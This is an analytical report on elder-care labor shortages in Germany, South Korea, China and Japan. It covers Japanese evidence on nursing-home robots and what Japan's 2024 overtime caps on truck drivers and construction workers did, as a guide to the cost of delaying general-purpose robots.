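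**Germany.** The Federal Statistical Office estimated in 2024 that Germany would need 2.15 million nurses and care workers in 2049, a third more than in 2019. This includes hospital staff, so the total isn't comparable with Japan's. If the share of each age group that works in nursing stays at its 2019 level, Germany will be about 690,000 workers short in 2049. If the share keeps growing as it did in the 2010s, the shortage will be 280,000. Both projections assume continued immigration. *Perception of Social Robots as Communication Partners in Healthcare for Older Adults* (Yamamoto, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) gives only the high end, "up to 700,000", as writing about care robots tends to do.

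German forecasters have also underestimated how many people would need care, the opposite of the error in Japan. In 2023 the statistical office calculated that the number would reach 5.6 million in 2035 if the risk of needing care at each age stayed constant. The actual number passed that level by the end of 2023. Germany had broadened its legal definition of care need in 2017, notably to include more people with dementia, and claims kept rising for years afterward. Forecasts that assume constant rates of care need leave out increases caused by a broader definition.

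In 2024, the Bank of Korea, South Korea's central bank, published the best-known estimate of the country's shortage of care workers. It put the shortage at 190,000 in 2022 and expected it to reach between 610,000 and 1.55 million by 2042, in a country with less than half of Japan's population. If relatives did the missing work, the shortage could disappear from the statistics, but the bank estimated that the relatives' lost earnings would equal between 2.1% and 3.6% of GDP in 2042.

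**China.** No official forecast for China seems comparable with these, and the number of people who need care is itself uncertain. A national survey in 2015 found about 40 million disabled or partly disabled people over 60. The next survey, in 2021, found about 35 million disabled people, even though the population had aged, because it used a different threshold for disability. To match Japan's present ratio of 30 care workers for every 100 people with care needs, China would need about 10.5 million care workers, and it has well under a million. But Chinese planners have long assumed that about 90% of old people will live at home and rely mainly on their families. If paid workers looked after only the other 10%, a little over a million would be enough at the same ratio.

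The same population figures can therefore produce a Chinese shortage of ten million care workers or one of a few hundred thousand, depending on whether one counts a daughter's unpaid work as meeting the need for care or as part of the shortage. Most Chinese people now reaching their seventies have several children, but the parents of the one-child years, who will follow them, often have only one, so the lower figure will become harder to defend over time.

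### What happens when the workers don't come

A country with a fifth fewer care workers than it needs mostly spreads them more thinly, rather than leaving a fifth of its frail people without a care worker. In 2022, Japan had about 31 care workers for every 100 people certified as needing care, up from about 23 in 2000. At the 2022 ratio, the 2.72 million workers needed in 2040 would serve about 8.8 million people. If the workforce stayed at its 2022 size, there would be 24 or 25 workers for every 100 of those people in 2040, about the same as in 2004.

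Japanese care did not collapse in 2004, which is a reason to doubt the more dramatic predictions. But the comparison understates the difficulty of 2040, because old people in 2004 were much more likely to live with their children, and more of those certified as needing care in 2040 will be over 85. The ratio of care workers to people certified has already begun to fall. It was about 30 per 100 in 2023, according to health ministry counts.

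Shortages are hitting home help first. A home helper works alone, travels between clients and is hard to replace at short notice. In Shiga prefecture, 85% of care providers were short of home helpers, compared with 72% for other care workers. ARC WATCHING's *介護事業での人材確保実行策の検討状況* (2025) reports that a health ministry survey found fewer home visits and fewer people receiving them, in cities as well as on remote islands, mainly for lack of staff. In October 2026 the head of an association of care facilities told reporters that about 200 municipalities, more than a tenth of the total, had no home-visit care at all. He spoke of "care collapse", but the phrase should be read with some caution because he had just asked the government for more money, as 福祉新聞's *基本報酬の増額求める 介護17団体が要望書* (2026) explains. Across all services, the number of users still grew by 97,600 in fiscal 2025, to 6.85 million, according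 to 福祉新聞's *介護費用が12兆円超 前年比2800億円増、過去最高〈厚労省〉* (2026).

Many nursing homes also lack staff. 溝川 (2026), in *2025年度 特別養護老人ホームの人材確保に関する調査について*, reports that 64% of surveyed special nursing homes, which are subsidized homes for people with serious needs, were short of staff in late 2025. That share was five percentage points lower than a year earlier, but the average shortfall had grown from 3.6 people to 5.5. Only about a quarter of the organizations approached replied, and those with staffing problems may have been more likely to reply.

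Waiting lists are a poor measure of the staff shortage. About 253,000 people with serious needs were waiting for a place in such a home in 2022, down from 292,000 in 2019, although the shortage had not eased. Families may have found a private home or given up applying. The lists also don't show whether a home has no free beds or has beds but nobody to work the night shift.

Bankruptcies are easier to count but harder to interpret, because providers can fail for lack of staff or lack of money. The credit research firm Tokyo Shoko Research recorded 172 bankruptcies among care providers in 2024, a record at the time, and nearly half of those providers offered home visits. The government sets the fees, and about 40% of care providers ran a deficit in the fiscal 2025 survey (福祉新聞, *介護報酬改定で処遇改善の必要性明記 厚労省が基本的視点案を発表*, 2026). When the health minister discussed failing day-care centers in October 2026,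 he pointed to the weak finances of small operators and the cost of driving clients to and from the centers (春夏冬, *デイサービス、小規模ほど赤字 上野厚労相「規模別・地域別に経営確認を」 2027年度報酬改定へ*, 2026). A robot that could lift people wouldn't have saved a center that couldn't cover its transport costs, unless it also cut the wage bill.

Relatives provide much of the care that there aren't enough workers to provide. Japan's 2022 employment survey found 6.3 million people looking after a family member, of whom 3.65 million also had a job. About 106,000 people had left a job during the previous year to provide care, three-quarters of them women. The shortage accounts for only part of this, since many people would look after a parent themselves even if helpers were plentiful. But someone who leaves work at 55 to care for her mother may never get a comparable job again, and every such departure takes a worker from another short-staffed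 employer.

When care is understaffed, the people who need it get fewer baths, wait longer for the toilet and spend more hours in bed. They may also die earlier. The economists Ann Stevens, Douglas Miller and colleagues found in 2015 that American death rates rise when unemployment falls, and that the extra deaths occur mostly among the old, especially women in nursing homes. Nursing homes also employ fewer care staff when unemployment falls, presumably because workers can find better jobs. The study can't rule out every other explanation, but overwork and commuting are unlikely to explain deaths among very old people in institutions. If understaffing is the reason, some people will die because of a care shortage years before the target date of any official forecast.

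## What have robots done in care homes, and what could they do?

Japan has spent more than a decade trying to ease its care shortage with machines, so its nursing homes are the best place to find out what robots can do for care. Few of the machines there look like robots. The most common is a sensor that detects when a resident gets out of bed and alerts the staff.

### What Japan counts as a care robot

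The Japanese government defines a robot as something that senses information, decides what to do based on it and takes a physical action in response. A bed sensor barely qualifies because its action is to set off an alarm. The official list of "care technology" is broader. Since April 2025 it has covered nine areas, one of which includes software for keeping care records.

The health ministry surveyed care providers in the autumn of 2025, and 35% of them replied. The table's first column of figures covers nursing homes, group homes and other services where people live or stay overnight. The last two cover all the providers in the survey that had bought the device.

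| Device | Residential services that have it | Buyers that no longer use it | Average price per device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring (mostly bed and room sensors) | 47% | 2% | ¥250,000 |
| Bathing aid | 26% | 3% | ¥3.3 million |
| Transfer aid | 16% | 19% | ¥570,000 |
| Mobility aid | 4% | 12% | ¥520,000 |
| Communication robot | 3% | 19% | ¥390,000 |
| Toileting aid | 2% | 13% | ¥420,000 |

Transfer aids help a care worker move someone, for example from a bed to a wheelchair. Some are machines that take the person's weight, and others are powered suits that the worker wears. Nearly a fifth of the providers that bought one have stopped using it. The true share may be higher, because the ministry oversampled providers that earn a bonus for using technology, which are presumably the keenest users.

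Actu Alt Plus' *Japon : maisons de retraite, le capteur plutôt que le robot* (2026) gives a higher figure for sensors, reporting that 66.7% of Japanese residential facilities use a bed sensor every day and 9.1% use a transfer aid. Both numbers come from the Japanese Care Work Foundation's survey of 8,955 care establishments as of October 1, 2025, published in July 2026. The two surveys took place at about the same time, so growth can't explain the gap between 47% and 66.7%. The most likely reason is that they group services differently, since the ministry's residential category includes thousands of small group homes for people with dementia. The figures for transfer aids are more consistent. If 16% of residential services have bought one and a fifth of buyers have stopped using it, about 13% still do, and some of those won't use it every day.

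Sensors have spread much further in care homes than transfer aids, even though the government is keener to promote transfer aids. Chiba prefecture, for example, bases its subsidy on up to ¥1 million for each transfer or bathing aid but only ¥300,000 for most other devices. Sensors are cheap, and staff don't have to move them around the home.

Robots have barely reached home help, where the shortage is worst. About 3% of home-visit services have monitoring devices and 2% have transfer aids.

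### Homes with robots employ more people

*Robots and labor in the service sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) is the most ambitious attempt to measure how these devices affect staffing. It covers 857 nursing homes that answered the Care Work Foundation's survey in 2017, when 26% of them had a robot of some kind. The homes with robots were larger than the rest and more likely to have a human resources manager, so a simple comparison can't show whether robots increased staffing or well-run homes were just more likely to buy them.

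To get around this, the researchers used an instrument, something that affects whether a home has robots but should not affect its staffing in any other way. Their instrument was the number of robots each prefecture planned to subsidize, divided by its number of nursing homes. In 2017 a prefecture typically paid half the price of a robot, up to ¥100,000 (about $1,000). Some prefectures planned no subsidies, and one planned to subsidize more than one robot per home. These plans came from a budgeting process that had little to do with any single home's management, yet they strongly predicted which homes had robots. An extra planned robot per home raised a home's chance of having one by 43 percentage points. If homes in generous prefectures also had more staff than similar homes elsewhere, the robots are a plausible cause.

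By this method, having robots raised the number of care workers by 28% and the number of nurses by 39%. The whole increase was in non-regular staff, who have part-time or temporary contracts. Homes with robots were also about 26 percentage points less likely to report trouble keeping staff, a problem for roughly a third of all the homes.

The direction of these effects is easier to believe than their size. The average home had 42 care workers, so 28% means about 12 more people, which is a lot to expect from a few bed sensors. A comparison with the same controls but without the instrument gives only 4% more care workers, which could be due to chance. Eggleston and colleagues suggest that this simpler estimate is too low because homes that struggle to hire are more eager to buy robots. That may be part of the reason, but it would have to explain a more than sixfold difference. The instrument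 may also reflect other differences in the generous prefectures, although the researchers controlled for other subsidies and found that labor markets were similar in prefectures with and without robot subsidies. The retention estimate is also very imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from about 2 to 50 percentage points.

The paper also mistakenly understates its largest estimate. Its regressions use logarithms, so a coefficient is close to a percentage change only when it is small. The coefficient for non-regular care workers is 1.06, which the paper describes as roughly a doubling. The exact conversion is nearly a tripling, which is even harder to believe.

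The survey did not record hours worked, so it cannot show whether robots saved labor. If a home replaces one full-time worker with two half-time workers, its headcount rises but its total hours stay the same. The researchers accept that robots may have had no effect on full-time-equivalent staffing.

*Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2024), a second study by three of the same researchers, followed homes between surveys in 2020 and 2022. It again found more staff and better retention in homes that adopted robots, especially among non-regular care workers. The effects were believable and much smaller than in the first study. In a summary for the Cato Institute, the researchers write that doubling the number of monitoring robots, from an average of about eight per home, was associated with 3% more care staff, or 1.2 extra people.

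Homes with more robots, particularly monitoring robots, used restraints less often and had fewer pressure ulcers, the sores people get from lying too long in one position. But homes with more mobility robots had more falls. These are correlations, and the robots may not be the cause. A good new manager, for example, might both buy sensors and use restraints less. The additional falls may also reflect residents' greater freedom to move, since people who are helped to walk have more chances to fall than people who stay in bed.

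Neither study shows that homes needed fewer workers per resident. The homes in the 2017 sample were nearly full, so extra staff meant more workers for about the same number of residents. In the later study, homes with more monitoring and transfer robots looked after more residents. They may have provided more care per worker, but confirming this would require data on hours worked.

The devices therefore probably helped homes keep staff, which is useful when workers are scarce. But nearly all of them are specialized, so restraining general-purpose robots would not mean giving up whatever good they have done.

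### Where the saved time goes

Sensors save staff some effort at night. The health ministry found that, among providers using monitoring devices, 40% had replaced fixed rounds with visits based on each resident's condition, and 36% had made their rounds less frequent. Only 3% had cut the number of staff on duty. A home still needs someone there in case two residents get up at once, so staff tend to use the time saved for other work or a proper break.

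Of the providers that bought a transfer aid, 84% said it had reduced the strain on staff, but only 39% said it had made work more efficient.

Some robots create extra work for care staff. In *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), the anthropologist James Wright describes his fieldwork in a nursing home in Kanagawa prefecture that was trying out three robots: a lifting machine called Hug, a furry robot seal called Paro and the small humanoid Pepper, which led exercise sessions. Care workers gave up on Hug within days because wheeling it from room to room took too long and it suited only a few residents. Paro was more popular, but one resident kept trying to pull its fur off, and another became so attached to it that she wouldn't eat or go to bed without it. Pepper needed a care worker beside it to get residents to join in. Staff also had to move, clean and charge the machines, and Wright concluded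 that this work took time away from residents.

His study covers one home and an earlier generation of robots. But providers have abandoned transfer aids and communication robots at a high rate, which fits what he saw, and the reviews that Eggleston and colleagues cite also list technical faults, maintenance and the need for staff to step in between residents and robots. Some of this extra work comes from robots being specialized, since staff have to fetch a single-purpose machine when someone needs it and put it away afterward. A general-purpose robot that could walk to the right room by itself would spare them this, though it would still need charging, cleaning and watching.

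### General-purpose robots, task by task

Japan's government published a plan for care robots in May 2026 as part of its wider robotics strategy. The plan aims for 700,000 robots in care by 2040, 7% of the 10 million Japan hopes to have in all. According to the health ministry, it starts with recording care data, serving and clearing meals, and cleaning and tidying rooms. It classes lifting and turning people, bathing, dressing, toileting, feeding and rehabilitation as harder tasks that need more technical development. The trials so far suggest this is the right order.

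**Carrying things** is the task at which robots are furthest along, and they already do it in working hospitals. Besides the wheeled humanoid that carried dishes in Nagoya, the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn has been testing Nurabot, a wheeled robot with arms that delivers medicine and supplies, at a hospital in Taichung since 2025. Foxconn has estimated that Nurabot could reduce nurses' workload by up to 30%, but this is a company's forecast for its own product. General-purpose robots are also least necessary for this task, since a motorized cart with shelves can do much of it.

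**Laundry and tidying.** At a Tokyo trade fair in October 2026, a reporter watched a robot called Ena shake out a T-shirt, fold it, put it in a tote bag and zip the bag closed (서, 2026, *'세탁물 정리하는 로봇, 삼킴 살피는 AI' 日 돌봄 해법은*). An employee of its maker, Enactic, was operating it remotely. The company is still developing Ena and is teaching it cleaning and laundry, which don't require a care worker. Zippers are difficult, so the demonstration is good evidence that Ena's hands are capable, but it doesn't show that software can do the job alone.

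**Turning, sitting up and dressing.** The Honolulu Star-Advertiser described a demonstration in early 2025 of AIREC, a 330-pound humanoid that Waseda University is developing with government money. It put one hand on a man's knee and the other on his shoulder and rolled him onto his side, as a care worker does to change a diaper or prevent pressure ulcers. It can also help someone sit up or put on socks. Shigeki Sugano, who leads the project, said that most humanoids rarely touch people, and that touching them safely takes much more precision because every body is different. The demonstration used a volunteer who lay still, which is easier than turning a frightened woman with dementia who grabs the robot's arm.

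**Lifting, bathing and toileting.** No robot in these trials lifted frail residents out of bed, washed them or took them to the toilet. These tasks take up much of care workers' day and do most of the damage to their backs. They are also tasks in which a robot's mistake could break a resident's hip.

Sugano did not expect AIREC to be ready for care homes until around 2030, at an initial price of at least ¥10 million. If it lasted five years, that would be at least ¥2 million a year. The homes in the 2017 study paid care workers roughly ¥270,000 a month, or ¥3.2 million a year, so the robot would have to do at least about 60% of a worker's job to cover its price, before counting maintenance. A robot that could also work at night would reach that more easily. His forecast is almost two years old, and robot software has improved quickly since. But a care home needs a machine that almost never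 drops anyone, and proving that takes time with real residents.

Many homes already have a cheaper way to get the easy jobs done. In the health ministry's survey, 39% of providers employed care assistants, who take over chores so that trained care workers can spend more time with residents. Most of the assistants clean, and many make beds and help with meals. About 60% of the 40 assistants in an earlier ministry trial were 60 or older. General-purpose robots are supposed to start with much the same chores, so for the next few years the realistic alternative to a robot that tidies rooms is often a retired neighbor who comes in for a few hours a day. Homes with such neighbors would lose little if robots were restrained, though homes in shrinking villages may not find anyone to hire.

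### What workers and residents will accept

Managers like care robots more than their staff do. When Eggleston and colleagues surveyed more than 700 nursing home managers in January 2020, 72% agreed that monitoring robots relieve workers' mental stress. In a separate government survey, only 42% of workers who had used such robots said the robots reduced the psychological burden. The questions differed, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. Managers also choose most of the equipment. Among providers with monitoring devices, 51% said that the idea came from a manager, 40% that a subsidy had prompted the purchase, and 34% that care workers or other front-line staff had proposed it.

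Workers care more about which tasks a robot does than about the robot itself. Nursing staff are fairly open to machines that lift, carry or handle paperwork, and more worried about machines that bathe, feed or keep people company. Relatives who look after someone at home appear to have similar preferences. In a Hungarian survey, they wanted robots to help with movement, household tasks and emergency calls but were hesitant about feeding and personal care. Takaki Ito, who works at a care home in Tokyo, told the *Star-Advertiser* that robots might one day provide care directly, but he didn't think they could understand everything about care. He hoped that people and robots would work together.

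What residents think is less clear, partly because many have dementia and can't easily answer a survey. Some studies have found that robots improve mood and reduce loneliness. Many residents will face a choice that a simple question about preferring robots or people doesn't capture. At three in the morning, with one care worker for the whole floor, they may have to choose between a robot now and a person in forty minutes. Some people would rather be washed by a machine even when a person is available, because being washed by a stranger is embarrassing. Homes that claim the higher technology bonus must ask residents about monitoring devices before using them and may switch them off for those who object. A similar rule for humanoids would be easy to write, but it would do little for residents of a home that had no staff to offer instead.

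### If homes needed a tenth fewer staff

If technology let every residential home in Japan run with 10% fewer care workers per resident, a home with 42 care workers would need about four fewer. That would cover most of the average shortfall of 5.5 people that 溝川 found in understaffed special nursing homes.

The national effect depends on how many care workers work in residential care, which has to be estimated. Japan has about 12,600 special nursing homes and health facilities of the kind in the 2017 study. At 42 care workers each, they would employ about 530,000. Japan also has about 24,000 other residential facilities, most of them much smaller. If those average 15 to 20 care workers, they would employ another 360,000 to 480,000. The total is roughly 950,000, or 44% of all care workers. If that share stays the same, residential care will need about 1.2 million of the 2.72 million workers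 projected for 2040. A 10% saving would be 120,000 workers, about a fifth of the 570,000 gap.

The rules already allow savings of this size in some homes. Since 2024, "specified facilities", which include many private retirement homes, have been able to operate with 0.9 care workers or nurses for every three residents instead of one. To qualify, a home must have monitoring devices in every room, headsets or similar devices for all its care workers, and record-keeping software. It must also run a trial of at least three months and show that staff worked shorter hours and spent a larger share of them on care, with no decline in residents' satisfaction.

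By mid-January 2026, only 27 of the more than 6,000 homes that could have applied were using the relaxed ratio, according to the health ministry. If each has about 20 care workers, the rule has so far reduced the number of workers needed by around 50. Even if every specified facility used it in full, the reduction would be about 13,000, or 2% of the gap.

Health facilities, where people recover after leaving hospital, may use an average of 1.6 workers at night instead of two if they have sensors for every resident. With 16-hour night shifts, that saves each facility about 2,300 hours of work a year, a little more than one full-time job. Across all 4,000 or so facilities, it would save about 5,000 jobs, less than 1% of the gap.

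Relaxing the minimum does little because most homes employ more people than the law requires. In the 2017 study, special nursing homes had on average one care worker or nurse for every 1.2 residents, counting each part-timer as one person, while the law required one for every three. Homes hire the extra staff to cover nights, baths and mealtimes, and lowering the legal minimum doesn't reduce that work. When the ministry asked specified facilities why they hadn't applied for the relaxed ratio, 38% said they weren't considering lower staffing at all.

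The government is aiming higher than 10%, with a labor-saving plan that calls for care to become at least 20% more efficient by 2040. In full-time equivalents, a fifth of the 2.06 million workers needed that year is about 410,000, nearly the whole gap of 430,000. If the planned 700,000 care robots provided all of that saving, each would have to do about 0.6 of a full-time job. No device now common in Japanese care homes does close to that much work.

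Residential care might achieve a 10% saving with sensors, headsets, better software and more care assistants, none of which restraint would affect. Saving 20% across all care, including home help, would probably take machines that can do many different jobs in an ordinary apartment. Restraint would put at risk the part of the saving that depends on those machines. If the government's order of tasks is right, a delay until 2035 would mostly postpone help with meals, cleaning and laundry. A delay until 2045, when the youngest of Japan's postwar baby boomers, born in 1949, will be 96, could also postpone help with lifting and bathing.

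## What happened when Japan capped overtime in trucking and construction?

If restraint kept capable robots out of aging economies until 2035 or 2045, those economies would have to get by with less labor than they want. Japan faced a similar constraint in April 2024, when new legal limits cut the hours that truck drivers and construction workers could work and no robot was ready to make up the difference.

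### The rules

Japan's overtime law took effect in 2019, but it gave trucking and construction five more years to prepare.

| | Truck drivers | Construction workers |
|---|---|---|
| Overtime per year | 360 hours, or 960 in special circumstances | 360 hours, or 720 in special circumstances |
| Overtime in the busiest months | No fixed limit | Under 100 hours in any month, and at most 80 on average over two to six months |
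| Main exception | Longer days on trips with nights away | No monthly limits for disaster recovery |

The yearly limits don't count work on rest days, and drivers may still average 80 hours of overtime a month, a level that Japanese authorities treat as strong evidence that overwork caused a fatal heart attack or stroke. Nordot reports that doctors also got a cap of 960 hours a year, but that emergency medical workers may do 1,860. The government thus allowed the most overtime where a loss of labor could lead to deaths.

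A separate standard limits drivers' time on duty, which includes breaks and waiting. The yearly maximum fell from 3,516 hours to 3,400, according to *行政の取り組みについて* (指田, 2026), a transport ministry presentation.

Most trucking firms already met the overtime limit. *持続可能な物流システムの構築に向けて* (2024) cites a survey in which about 29% of all firms, and 39% of long-haul firms, had drivers who worked more than 960 hours of overtime.

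### The forecast

Before the cap, NX Research Institute, a logistics consultancy, calculated that Japan would lack 14.2% of the trucking capacity it needed in fiscal 2024 and 34.1% in fiscal 2030. With shortfalls of that size, a truck that used to come five days a week would come four days a week in 2024 and three in 2030 (北條, 2025, *2024年度の自動車貨物輸送はどうなったのか*).

The forecast assumed that drivers would spend no more than 3,300 hours a year on duty, that nobody would adapt, and that freight would stay at its fiscal 2019 level. It was therefore closer to a warning than a prediction. The assumed limit was also slightly stricter than the law, which allows up to 3,400 hours if a firm and its workers agree.

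In a transport ministry breakdown, the expected shortfall for 2024 ranged from 9% in the northeast to 20% in Chugoku, at the western end of the main island. It was 33% for shippers of farm and fish products, presumably because fresh food often travels a long way to the big cities.

### Why the trucks kept coming

Japan avoided the predicted breakdown. The transport ministry's *総合物流施策大綱（2026年度～2030年度）* (2026), the cabinet's five-year logistics plan, concludes that the country largely overcame the 14% shortfall, with some limits on shipments but no major disruption. The government was judging its own policies, but the tonnage supports that conclusion. 北條 estimates from seven months of data that commercial trucks carried 2.51 billion tons in fiscal 2024, slightly more than the 2.49 billion in the last year before the cap.

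Both figures are far below the 2.83 billion tons of fiscal 2019. Freight fell by a tenth in the first year of the pandemic and never recovered, so the forecast's baseline was already out of date. Trucks were expected to be unable to carry 400 million tons of freight in 2024, but demand for about 300 million tons of that had disappeared.

Lower demand plays a much smaller part in the government's own accounting. The Cabinet Secretariat's *「2030年度に向けた政府の中長期計画」の進捗状況と次期「総合物流施策大綱」の策定に向けた対応* divides the gap as follows, in percentage points of the capacity needed.

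| Adjustment | Planned for 2024 | Estimated result |
|---|---|---|
| Less waiting and loading time | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Fuller trucks | 6.3 | 8.6 |
| Shift to rail and ships | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Fewer repeat deliveries to homes | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| Other, including a higher speed limit for trucks | not planned | 1.4 |
| Less freight and similar changes | not planned | 1.4 |
| Total | 14.5 | 13.6 |

The 1.4 points attributed to less freight are hard to reconcile with the logistics plan's figures, which show tonnage falling by about 12% between 2019 and 2024. That alone would close most of a 14% gap without any policy. 北條's version is more convincing, but it exceeds the gap by 150 million tons, because it adds 250 million tons for fuller trucks to the 300 million tons of lost freight. Japan should then have had trucks to spare, but many carriers say they didn't. 北條 warns that national totals hide differences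 between regions, products and seasons, and spare trucks in one region or season don't relieve a shortage in another.

### Fuller trucks and long waits

Trucking firms did use more of their trucks' capacity. The load factor, which measures the share of capacity in use over all the kilometers a truck drives, including empty return trips, rose from 37.8% in fiscal 2019 to 40.0% in fiscal 2023 and 41.3% in the first seven months under the cap. Nearly two-thirds of the gain came before the cap, while firms were preparing for it, though they also had other reasons to fill their trucks, such as fuel prices. Firms could fill them by combining several customers' goods, taking larger and less frequent orders, and finding cargo for the return trip.

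These gains may be getting harder to make. JILS, a Japanese logistics association, surveyed 299 people in the industry and among its customers in March 2026. In *物流2024年問題の影響と現状に係る実態調査* (2026), 22% said their outgoing trucks were fuller than a year earlier, down from 28% in the previous survey, and the share reporting emptier trucks rose from 8.5% to 12%.

Waiting at loading docks hardly changed. 指田 compares surveys of drivers' trips from fiscal 2020 and 2024. Average time on duty fell by 40 minutes, to 11 hours 46 minutes, but waiting and loading fell by only one minute, to 3 hours 2 minutes. Drivers' days got shorter because they drove about 50 minutes less. 小島 (2026) points out in *物流2024年問題の現状と課題* that trucking firms had to cut the driving that earns them money and make more use of expressways.

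Shippers control the docks and often pay nothing when drivers wait. From April 2025, the government required all shippers to try to shorten waits, and from April 2026, the logistics law requires the largest to appoint a chief logistics officer, according to its official English outline. In JILS's 2026 survey, 38% of respondents said waits at pickup had become shorter over the past year, and 52% saw no change. These answers may not show real progress, because 40% had also reported shorter waits a year earlier, soon after the ministry's measurements had found almost no reduction.

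### Relays, trains and foreign drivers

In relay driving, two drivers share a long route. 指田 gives the example of a 1,000-kilometer round trip between Fukuoka and Hyogo, which keeps a driver on duty for 16 hours, often with an empty truck on the way back. If a driver from each end goes to Hiroshima and they swap loads there, both are home in about nine hours. Together they deliver two loads in 17.5 hours of work instead of 32.

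Nearly all of that saving comes from filling the return trips. A single driver who found a return load in Hyogo could deliver both loads in about 16 hours. So relays make long routes legal and the job more bearable, but they don't save much labor by themselves. The government doesn't list relays separately in its accounting, and in 2026 it was still preparing a bill to support relay stations near expressways.

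The shift to rail and ships has probably reversed. The 1.3-point estimate used figures for fiscal 2022, when trains and coastal ships moved 55.3 billion ton-kilometers (a ton-kilometer is one ton carried one kilometer). The logistics plan's latest figures total 53.5 billion, slightly less than in 2019. Natural disasters made shippers wary of rail, and bad weather and engine trouble kept ships in port.

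Foreign drivers arrived too late to help in the first year. The government added trucking to its skilled-worker visa in March 2024, but applicants must pass a Japanese-language test and a job test and then get a Japanese driving license. The Cabinet Secretariat expected the first applicants to qualify in the spring of 2025. The government initially capped the number of drivers at 24,500 over five years for trucks, buses and taxis combined. Even if all of them drove trucks, they would make up about 3% of Japan's truck drivers.

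### Prices, pay and broken rules

Customers now pay more for transport. Three-quarters of the 214 shippers in JILS's survey said their transport costs per unit had risen in fiscal 2025, mostly by around 10%. That figure is probably too high. The only larger option was 20% or more, so a company whose costs had risen 5% would also have chosen "around 10%". The official index of road freight prices was only 5.7% above its 2020 level in late 2024, compared with 9.1% for business services in general. In JILS's *2024年度 物流コスト調査報告書【概要版】* (2025), logistics costs averaged 5.44% of companies' sales, up from 5.00% a year earlier, which is about ¥4 more on a product that sells for ¥1,000.

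Little of the money reached drivers. Between 2020 and 2024, the yearly income of heavy-truck drivers rose 8%, to ¥4.92 million, while their hours fell 2%, to 2,484. Consumer prices also rose about 8%, so their purchasing power did not grow. Drivers of smaller trucks got only 4% more, which was less than inflation. Pay has risen a little faster since then, with union-negotiated raises in trucking reaching 3.9% in 2026, but the average for all industries was 5.3%. Many trucking firms cannot afford larger raises because they can pass on only about 37% of their cost increases, which ranks trucking 27th out of 30 industries.

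There is no sign of a mass exit of drivers since the cap, though before it took effect, drivers told Malay Mail (2023) that people who needed the overtime pay would leave the job. Asia News Network's *Crisis in Japan as country relies on foreign workers to secure transportation* reports that the number of drivers has stayed flat, but 47% of them were 50 or older in 2025.

Some firms ignored the rules. In fiscal 2024, inspectors audited 713 trucking firms and found that 358 had broken the working-time standards, most often by keeping drivers on duty too long in a single day. Inspectors probably visit firms they suspect more often, so the share among all firms is presumably lower. The ministry looked more closely at four firms that had broken these standards and found that drivers at two of them had worked between 1,260 and 1,594 hours of overtime in a year.

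Nobody has measured how much of the gap such violations closed, and the government's table does not include them. Freeway Japan's *Fact-Finding Survey on SMEs* (2026) found that 84.6% of logistics drivers reported no change in their overtime. Their employers may have ignored the cap, or they may never have worked enough hours for it to matter. The figure may also mean very little, since all 316 respondents worked at small businesses and few may have been drivers. For example, 11 of 13 drivers giving that answer would produce 84.6%.

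The Cabinet Office figures in *Japan's Working Hours at Record Low in Fiscal 2024* are better evidence that the cap had an effect. Average hours in transport and postal services fell by 38.4 that year, more than in any other major industry and twice the national average.

### Slower and choosier service

JILS found that 58.5% of its respondents could still ship goods as before, but only 23% of shippers had gone through fiscal 2025 without a late shipment, a load left behind or a refusal. Nearly 70% had sometimes accepted longer delivery times or fewer deliveries. Among the 85 logistics firms, 61% had turned down jobs, and 65% had dropped or cut back unprofitable customers or were negotiating to do so.

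Small customers may have fared worse than these figures suggest. Two-thirds of the respondents' companies had sales of at least ¥10 billion a year, and carriers try hardest to keep customers of that size. Remote places also have fewer alternatives. Shippers in the survey were most worried about long routes into Kyushu, in the far southwest. According to The Japan Times (2025), the only tunnel between Hokkaido, in the north, and the main island is for trains, so trucking firms must often send cargo by ferry, which adds time and expense.

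The cap doesn't seem to have caused a wave of business failures. The credit research firm Teikoku Databank counted 46 logistics companies that went bankrupt in 2024 because of labor shortages, up from 39 in 2023. In construction the number rose from 91 to 99.

The government now expects a smaller gap in 2030 than NX did. The transport ministry's *2030年度に想定される輸送力不足への対応方針* puts it at 7% if recent trends continue and at 25% if freight returns to its 2019 level while drivers become scarcer. The planned measures are supposed to add 25.7 points of capacity, enough to close even the 25% gap. But 7.5 of those points depend on shorter waits, on which Japan has made little progress. Another 6.4 depend mainly on rail, ships and aircraft, and Japan has recently lost ground on rail and ships. The logistics plan also aims for 1,000 self-driving trucks by 2030. Restraining general-purpose robots would not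 affect these trucks, because they are specialized machines.

### Construction

The cap's effect on construction is harder to isolate because costs were already rising quickly. The government's standard daily wage for workers on public projects rose 5.2% in 2023, 5.9% in 2024 and 6.0% in 2025. The cap may explain part of the small acceleration, but the 5.2% increase came before the cap took effect.

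The overtime cap was at most one cause of the difficulties at many troubled construction projects, because materials had also become more expensive. The National Theatre in Tokyo closed for rebuilding in October 2023, after two tenders had failed to produce a contractor. By the end of that year, the estimated cost of building the site for the 2025 World Expo in Osaka had nearly doubled to ¥235 billion. Both happened before the cap took effect, though bidders on multi-year projects knew it was coming and had probably allowed for it. In Tokyo's Nakano ward, a developer raised its cost estimate for a large redevelopment by more than ¥90 billion in 2024, and the ward abandoned the plan the next year.

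The simplest way for a building site to comply with the cap is to close on Saturdays. A site that works five days a week instead of six takes 20% more weeks to finish, unless it hires more people or finds faster methods. Such delays are a problem when the deadline is fixed, as it was for the Expo. Its organizers asked in 2023 for an exemption from the cap and didn't get one. The Expo opened on time in April 2025, but a few countries' pavilions weren't finished.

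For disaster recovery, the law waives the monthly limits but keeps the yearly limit of 720 hours. This exception mattered almost at once, because an earthquake struck the Noto Peninsula on January 1, 2024, three months before the cap took effect. According to the logistics plan, the early response suffered because the peninsula has few roads and the earthquake had damaged main roads and ports. More overtime would not have solved that. But rebuilding takes years, and builders working in Noto aren't available for projects elsewhere.

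The exception for disaster repairs does not cover routine maintenance, so a crew replacing an old sewer pipe before it fails must keep to the ordinary monthly overtime limits. If labor is short, such preventive work is likely to wait longer. The logistics plan calls for urgent maintenance of aging infrastructure, citing a road collapse in Yashio, near Tokyo, in January 2025. Whether robots could do much of this maintenance remains an open question.

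### What this implies for restraint

Japan coped with the cap on drivers' overtime partly because trucking had a lot of slack. More than 60% of truck capacity went unused in 2019, and freight such as canned food can wait a few days for a fuller truck. Nursing homes have much less slack because their beds are nearly full and residents who need the toilet need help right away, so trucking is a poor guide to what would happen in care. Construction is in between, since people can usually postpone a new office tower but not the repair of a burst water main.

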